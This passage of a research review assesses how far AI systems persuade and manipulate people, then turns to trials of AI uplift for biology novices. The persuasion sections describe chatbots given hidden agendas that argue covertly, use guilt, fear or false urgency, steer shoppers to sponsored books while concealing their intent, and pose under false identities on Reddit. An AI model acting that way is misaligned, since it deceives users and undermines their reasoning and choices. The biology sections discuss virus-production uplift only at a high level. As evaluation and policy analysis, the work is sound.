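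Effects on attitudes did not predict these effects on action. Of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, those that most increased support for a petition were no better at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques produced the largest, 23.7 points.

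A plausible reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Signing rose mostly among participants who already supported the petition and so could sign without changing their minds. Attitudes changed mostly among the other participants, who could become much less opposed to the petition and still not sign it.

These results are a reason not to use opinion shifts as a stand-in for behaviour, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated. The first result rests on only 15 points, so it is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction, and the second is even less precise. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which leaves little variation to predict. Overall, the effects on opinions and behaviour were both clearly positive.

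The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

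The AI did more than three times as well as the canvassers, but under conditions that favored it. The canvassers had to type, and the study got strangers to stop and listen for both sides, which is usually part of a canvasser's job. The stakes were also low, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, and a large or recurring donation might be much harder to win.

### Testing for manipulation

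Persuading someone with good evidence is not usually harmful, so Google DeepMind's evaluation concentrates on manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or undermines a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and the company used some of the results in its safety report for the model.

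Each participant considered a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two health supplements. They gave their view before and after discussing the matter with the model. They then had chances to act on their final view, such as donating their bonus to a campaign group, investing it, or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

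Engagement was more tightly controlled here than in the political studies. Conversations had to last at least five turns, and participants could not leave the browser window because the researchers didn't want them looking up the invented organisations. Outside the study, checking whether a charity exists is one of the easiest defences against manipulation.

The comparison group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. The results therefore show how much more the model influenced people than biased written material did, which is a harder test than comparing it with a neutral video. The model beat the cards most clearly in finance, less so in policy and least in health. Without an explicit instruction to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening the health beliefs people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which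 posed as reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing. The model's safeguards may also have made it duller on health, and participants found it more repetitive there. Results in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures.

The evaluation also separates how often a model manipulates (its propensity) from how well its attempts to influence people work (its efficacy). One version of the model was told to use techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another had a hidden goal but was not told to use those techniques, and was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about policy at similar rates, though the explicit instructions affected some outcomes in finance and health.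 Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

It helps to separate the frequency of manipulative techniques from their efficacy because the two measures depend on forced engagement to different degrees. Researchers can count manipulative techniques in any suitable transcripts, including those of conversations people chose to have. Measuring efficacy requires before-and-after data, which so far have come from paid participants. Neither measure describes everyday use. The 8.8% figure comes from a model with a hidden agenda, and the efficacy measure includes every change of belief in the intended direction, even those that followed an honest argument.

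### The people who would talk anyway

*Nature* published the peer reviews of the election study. One reviewer wrote that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey platform may be unusually open to its arguments, whereas voters in a real campaign are distracted, cynical or reluctant. Another reviewer asked when participants dropped out, since those willing to continue might also be easier for AI to persuade.

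Lin and colleagues largely agreed. They added a passage to the paper saying that getting voters to choose to engage "will present a major challenge", particularly supporters of the other side, who had moved the most. They also accepted that people who sign up for surveys and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than other people. To avoid influencing the election, they told participants the experiment's purpose before election day, so they have no evidence about actual votes.

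Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics shifted their views less, and people who trusted AI shifted theirs more. Someone who chooses to start a political argument with a chatbot is probably both more political and more trusting of AI than average, so the two tendencies would work against each other. These trials can't show which would be stronger, because none of them included a group that could choose whether to talk to the chatbot.

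There is strong evidence that a conversation with a model changes opinions once it happens. Researchers have found the effect in several countries, with many models and on hundreds of issues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that a shift still visible after months is hard to explain as inattention or as people telling researchers what they want to hear. The trials don't measure how many people would start such a conversation, how much of it they would read, or how often they would come back.

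Those unknowns could matter more than any difference between models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite work suggesting that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is per viewing. If the same is true of chatbots, a moderately persuasive model that millions of people use every day could shift more opinions than the model that was most persuasive in every paid trial.

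## Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to measure how far it could shift people's opinions while they used it for other things. It offered web search, file uploads, voice and a phone app, much like ChatGPT, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

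Participants had four weeks to get used to the chatbot and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. Anyone who already used another chatbot could import its notes on their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. A control group of 1,106 got the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also got the chatbot without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, as in the paid trials, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

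The hidden instruction let the chatbot bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot could add a sentence or two about it, at most once per conversation. A separate AI model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about money and work, so the choice of topic made persuasion easier.

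Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on payments of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. The covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21 points.

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The interval for the referendum runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up. Because the covert effect was so small, the researchers dropped a survey planned for four weeks after the last one, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

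### Why the covert effect was ten times smaller

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. Over the next three weeks, the share rose to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken about 11 weeks in total.

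The 60% figure includes any mention of UBI, even when the chatbot didn't argue its assigned side. When told to oppose UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's supposed benefits. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot led to a 51-percentage-point increase in the share who heard the assigned side argued.

Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who heard the argument still moved less than those in the overt conversation. The complier effect (the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment) was only 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.51 gives about 0.035, which matches the average effect apart from rounding.

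The gap is tenfold because about half the group never heard the argument, which halved the average effect, and those who heard it moved only about a fifth as far as people in the overt conversation. Even if the chatbot had reached every user in the same way, it would have moved opinion by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

These factors are rough. The confidence interval for the complier effect runs from zero to 0.136, so the factor of five could be as small as 2.6 or far larger. The average also combines groups with different ratios. The overt conversation moved attitudes about four times as far as the covert chatbot did among people who had opposed UBI (0.22 against 0.057), and about nineteen times as far among people who had supported it (0.42 against 0.022). Velez and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and the covert estimates are noisy, but the difference is a reason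 not to treat ten as a constant.

### Other differences between the two treatments

The covert and overt treatments differed in several ways besides whether people had to engage, and some of those differences would shrink the effect even among people who had to take part. The factor of ten therefore can't be read as the amount by which forced engagement inflates persuasion results.

One is the amount of argument. In each conversation where it raised UBI, the covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Participants who heard their assigned side argued did so in 2.7 conversations on average, so their total over eight weeks was very roughly 150 words. That is not so far below 212, although an overt conversation about UBI probably contains a lot of argument in sentences that don't name it.

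Participants in the overt group also answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while those in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues found a complier effect of 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect, among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening to discuss UBI within a day of completing the survey. This suggests that the effect fading over time could account for perhaps half of the fivefold difference. However, these respondents selected themselves by what they happened to talk about that day, so they may differ from everyone else.

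The treatments also differed in how openly the chatbot argued. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing with them may resist, or may pay closer attention to what it says. The experiment can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of length and timing, because no group had a long covert conversation about UBI or a short overt one.

An earlier test on the same platform comes closer to isolating the effect of a compulsory topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. So covert persuasion worked fairly well when participants had to bring up the subject themselves, although the chatbot could also argue at length here instead of mentioning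 its view in passing. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and was almost gone by the final survey.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They ran participants' earlier conversations through the covert chatbot to predict who would give it the most openings to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift any more than the other group's.

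This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants in the covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation had the same effect, the group with the most openings would have moved only about 0.03 further than the group with the fewest, a difference that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

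Participants could choose their topics freely, but Velez and colleagues paid them $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Participants averaged about eight a week, and some of those conversations probably took place only because of the money. The researchers think the payments gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than it would get in ordinary use, though people trying to meet a weekly quota may also read the replies less carefully. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

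### How often people bring up politics

A model trying to persuade users covertly needs them to raise a relevant topic, and political topics are uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai broadly related to politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic produced these figures by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions about each.

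Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of the company's public data, similarly found that politics was the subject of about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of those political conversations ended in an explanation and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, which is one reason UBI was a promising choice.

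Elections change these numbers a good deal. Free Systems estimates that a May primary raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. That is roughly ten times the September share, and an average over a quiet month would miss this increase, which came when many people were deciding how to vote.

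The share of conversations about elections also differs from the share of people who have them, as a reader of Free Systems pointed out. If someone has ten conversations a week and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance of at least one such conversation over eight weeks is about a third. The real proportion of users is probably lower, because people interested in politics will have many of these conversations and others will have none, but it could still be far above half a percent. Claude's users may also be unusual, since their most common requests concern business and schoolwork.

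Velez and colleagues expect the people who ask chatbots about politics to be highly engaged and therefore harder to persuade, as engaged people were in the paid trials. That seems right for a presidential election, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may have no opinion.

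The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a self-described liberal Democrat asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop the Republican candidate. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that Claude was pursuing an agenda, but for a chatbot with one, a user who wants an answer and is about to act on it is a far better opportunity to persuade than a passing remark about UBI.

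### What persuasion costs the persuader

To expose more users to political persuasion, a company could have its chatbot raise politics unprompted, but users would probably notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The episode attracted press coverage and ridicule, which would undermine an attempt to influence people quietly.

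Even the restrained chatbot in the UBI experiment made a slightly worse impression on its users. Compared with the control group, they were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say it was trying to persuade them, 0.12 more inclined to call it biased, and 0.11 less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in the platform was no lower, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But they were paid for regular use, so the experiment was unlikely to detect people who would otherwise have left.

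More forceful persuasion would probably put off more users. Participants rated the overt conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than the chat about autumn. The researchers also generated overt replies to messages the covert chatbot had received, and used a separate AI model to predict which reply users would prefer. It predicted the covert reply in 67% of cases. A company with many competitors might not want to risk losing users for a small shift in opinion.

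Political campaigns, by contrast, still have to find an audience. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom how they would feel about being contacted by a political campaign. Each participant named a political issue they cared about and read a short description of a campaign that disagreed with them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign offered information or open persuasion, and whether the conversation partner was a human or a chatbot.

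People disliked both persuasion and AI. On seven-point scales, persuasive intent raised the perceived threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. AI raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27, but did more harm to the reputation of the organisation behind the campaign, worsening opinions of it by about half a point in both countries.

AI made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part, which averaged a little below the middle of the scale whether the partner was a person or a machine. British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. AI outreach might therefore reach some people whom canvassers can't, while annoying many others. Participants only read about an imaginary invitation, so their answers don't measure how many people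 would reply to a real one.

Some commentators think obstacles like these have mostly confined AI persuasion to studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that the study results do not carry over to the outside world, because nobody can point to AI persuasion working there.

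The absence of visible cases is some evidence against very large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants and a control group to find a covert effect barely distinguishable from zero. Without a control group, a shift of one percentage point would be impossible to separate from everything else that affects an election.

### Persuasion inside a task people want done

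Exposure is a much smaller obstacle when people ask a chatbot to help them choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it afterwards. Some used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

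Two experiments tested five ways of promoting the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of their answers about the books that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Condition | Promotion of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
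|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | First in the list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Chatbot steers people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Chatbot steers people and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

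Chatting by itself made little difference, since the gap between the two placement conditions could easily be due to chance. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that only listed those books first. The warning and labels reduced that share by less than six points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent weakened the effect, but twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as would have by chance, and few of them noticed.

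The chatbots seem to have persuaded people partly by making the other books sound dull. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added caveats when describing the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. This is only a correlation, because the techniques a model used could depend on the person it was talking to.

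Before participants learned about the sponsorship, they could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. A simpler reading is that few people in any condition cared much about their choice, since most gave up their book for a dollar when the average price was $7.40. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition and by one point in the search condition.

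This result is so different from the covert UBI result mainly because the user's request gives the chatbot a chance to persuade. Someone who asks for a thriller has to read about thrillers, and the chatbot chooses which ones to show and how to describe them. It doesn't have to change an opinion the person already holds, and the person chooses minutes later, before the effect has time to fade.

The study still involved some forced engagement. Participants earned $2 for about 11 minutes of work, had to use the tool they were given, and agreed not to look up the books elsewhere. Real shoppers spend their own money and can read reviews, compare prices or put off buying. The effect might be much smaller in a real shop, especially for expensive products. But the correction for exposure is modest, because many people already use chatbots this way. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45%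 of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. A voter who wants help with an obscure judicial race is in a similar position to someone choosing a book, though such requests are still rare.

### The Reddit experiment

One field experiment studied people who had asked to hear opposing arguments, but without their knowledge. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. According to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE, one AI account argued that paying teachers differently by subject would create a hierarchy within schools. The original poster gave the reply a delta and appreciated being made to consider points they had overlooked.

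A draft of the results reported that the AI accounts earned deltas several times as often as human users. Nobody paid the forum's users to engage, so the study is a useful complement to survey experiments. But these users were looking for counterarguments, so the result is weak evidence about people who aren't. A delta is also a public acknowledgement of a good point, which may reflect a much smaller change of mind than a shift on a survey scale. Some of the AI accounts claimed false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, so part of their success may have come from invented experiences that an honest chatbot could not use.

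The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules banned undisclosed AI content, and none of the users had consented to take part. The researchers replied that the subject was important and that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable. The moderators answered that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people who didn't know they were being studied. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish the results.

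Asking people to consent to a persuasion study may change how they behave in it. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not say what it would be about. That may have put some of them on their guard, but they had agreed to take part.

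## Biology trials, on paper and in the laboratory

AI helped biology novices a great deal in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, but it made no clear difference to how many people finished the work in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Both teams used models from around the middle of 2025, so the choice of AI probably doesn't explain the different results.

### Questions answered at a computer

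The computer-based study came mainly from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It used eight sets of biology tests. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each, with or without AI. People working with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

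The headline result of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which the paper labels as an interval for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so reading an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. That is still a large gain, though novices with AI got most questions wrong.

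In some tests, the novices with AI did better than experts without it. On a set of virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time by design, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts.

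AI made no detectable difference on one long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if the suspected explanation is right, some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information, and an attacker who already had the right papers would gain less from AI.

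The written results also depend heavily on ten people. Each answered many questions, so the average for this group is fairly precise, but another ten novices might use AI much better or worse. Some participants had previously worked on evaluating language models, which is unusual among novices in biology.

About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. Another possible explanation is that many of the questions never triggered a safeguard, since a virology test question can look much like a student's homework.

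### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored novices using AI. Models alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. A novice who pasted each question into the model and copied its answer could have scored much higher than the participants did after hours of work.

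This seems to be partly because novices didn't trust the models enough. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who can't follow the biology may reject a correct answer because a web page appears to contradict it. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. The comparison is also a little unfair to the novices, because researchers can pick the best model after marking the answers, while a novice has to guess which one to believe.

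The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But this result is weak evidence that the humans added much, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting answers to that test early.

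If users are the bottleneck, practice would raise measured uplift, but an attacker may also be able to skip the learning and give the model the whole task. So for questions a model can answer alone, its own score is a better guide to what a sensible attacker could obtain than a hesitant novice's score. The same isn't true of laboratory work, because somebody still has to handle the samples.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

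The trial by Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't replicate by itself. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

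Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
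| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and make more progress, even though it did not help more of them finish in the time available.

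The trial tightly controlled participants' time, with sessions five days a week, and offered a completion bonus on top of the hourly wage. Participants couldn't message anyone for help, and staff told them what to achieve but not how. About a sixth dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures.

Within the sessions, participants could mostly choose which task to work on, try again as often as they liked, and use any or none of the models provided. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image to a model. The main result is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, which depends on how much the AI group chose to use the models after four hours of general training that both groups received.

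People who used AI more did not do detectably better. The researchers could test this only for cell culture, where enough people succeeded, and found that heavier use went with somewhat higher odds of success (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73). The interval is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The amount of AI use was also not randomized. People who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit.

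Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters as with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

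Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were more cautious, predicting 12% and 27%, but still expected AI to more than double the success rate. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had low statistical power to detect a real effect. Given the success rate seen without AI, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

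The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the rate of completing the three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the effect on the others. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial. AI probably helped a little, a doubling of the success rate is possible, and a fourfold improvement for an average novice is unlikely.

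For a threat assessment, AI's effect on the most able novices may matter more than its average effect. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence required success at both cloning and virus production. If success at those two had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The real figures were roughly two to three times as high, presumably because the same capable people succeeded at each. Very few people completed the sequence, but the results suggest that some able novices can do so in eight weeks without AI. The trial was too small to show how much AI helps people like them.

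The laboratory result conflicts with the computer-based one less than the headlines suggest, because the two studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to separate questions, so each one raised the score. The laboratory trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks, so a person who improved at two but failed the third counted as a failure. AI could therefore help usefully throughout the trial and barely change the final figure.

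### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Many people attributed the laboratory result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice may still not recognise them. If this is the main barrier, better models may not help novices much, because text can't supply that experience.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to test this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a collaboration between SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them.

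Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) made the correct product. The original analysis implied a success rate of only about 21% in the hands-on work because it recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and the notebooks show that many then used the wrong ones.

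About half of the people who requested materials went wrong at a step that a model could in principle have solved for them. The transcripts show that models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% figure is an upper estimate. People who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, so the others might have failed later anyway. The internet group did about as well at cloning without any wrong advice from a model. Wrong advice therefore better explains why AI added so little than why most novices failed. More than half of the 29 who made the right choices still failed, so lack of hands-on skill remains a substantial part of the explanation.

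Some SecureBio scientists think people exaggerate this barrier too. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point out that 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

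The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But success rates on the later tasks were only 7% to 18%, after weeks of full access to a well-equipped laboratory. Also, students in a competition usually have teachers. So novices can pick up some laboratory skills quickly, but this evidence doesn't show that they can combine them in a long procedure unaided.

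### How quickly the result dates

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The older models also did much worse with poorly written prompts, and novices often don't know what information to include. Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from the users was therefore partly due to the models. A model that can work out what a confused beginner is trying to ask helps the same person more.

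If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the hands-on work, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task. The actual figure was 16%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This rough estimate is optimistic for the reasons given above, and virus production would still have stopped most people from finishing the core tasks. Even so, it shows that a trial's result can change from no effect to a large one because models stop making a particular mistake.

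The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to the models available in the summer of 2025, and an evaluator shouldn't use it as the uplift from a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. They published it in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, so the models they tested were already older systems when policymakers first read the result. Any two-month laboratory trial that needs careful analysis will have a similar problem.

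Other parts of the trial should remain useful for longer. The success rates in the internet group don't depend on how good AI is, and they show where novices get stuck without it. Researchers can also use the records of each step to see which obstacles came from bad advice. They can then test whether a new model would give better advice at those points, which is much cheaper than recruiting another 153 people.

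Testing a model's advice on paper can't fully replace a new laboratory trial, because better advice doesn't guarantee better results. The forecasters who expected AI to more than double novices' success rate knew that models did very well on biology tests, but they were too optimistic. Active Site plans to repeat and refine its trial as models change. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published yet.

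### Other laboratory studies

An earlier pilot had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task that involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. None of them had laboratory experience. Five had internet access, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

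On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If AI had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would have occurred about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. One person in each group failed the final test for the protein, leaving three confirmed successes with AI and two without.

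The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so that everyone would complete as much of the task as possible. This made the study safer and more informative about where people struggle, but it reduced the difference that AI could make. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test needs a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. The later laboratory trial nearly met that condition, but almost nobody could finish its task with AI either. A task of moderate difficulty would give the most statistical information, but it may be less like the work a real attacker would have to do.

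Watching the participants was more useful than counting their successes. In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it confidently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and some volunteers found its voice and interruptions distracting. The team switched to o1, which seemed to stop inventing buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Recording only whether people finished would miss these problems, and a better interface could fix some of them without improving the model's knowledge of biology.

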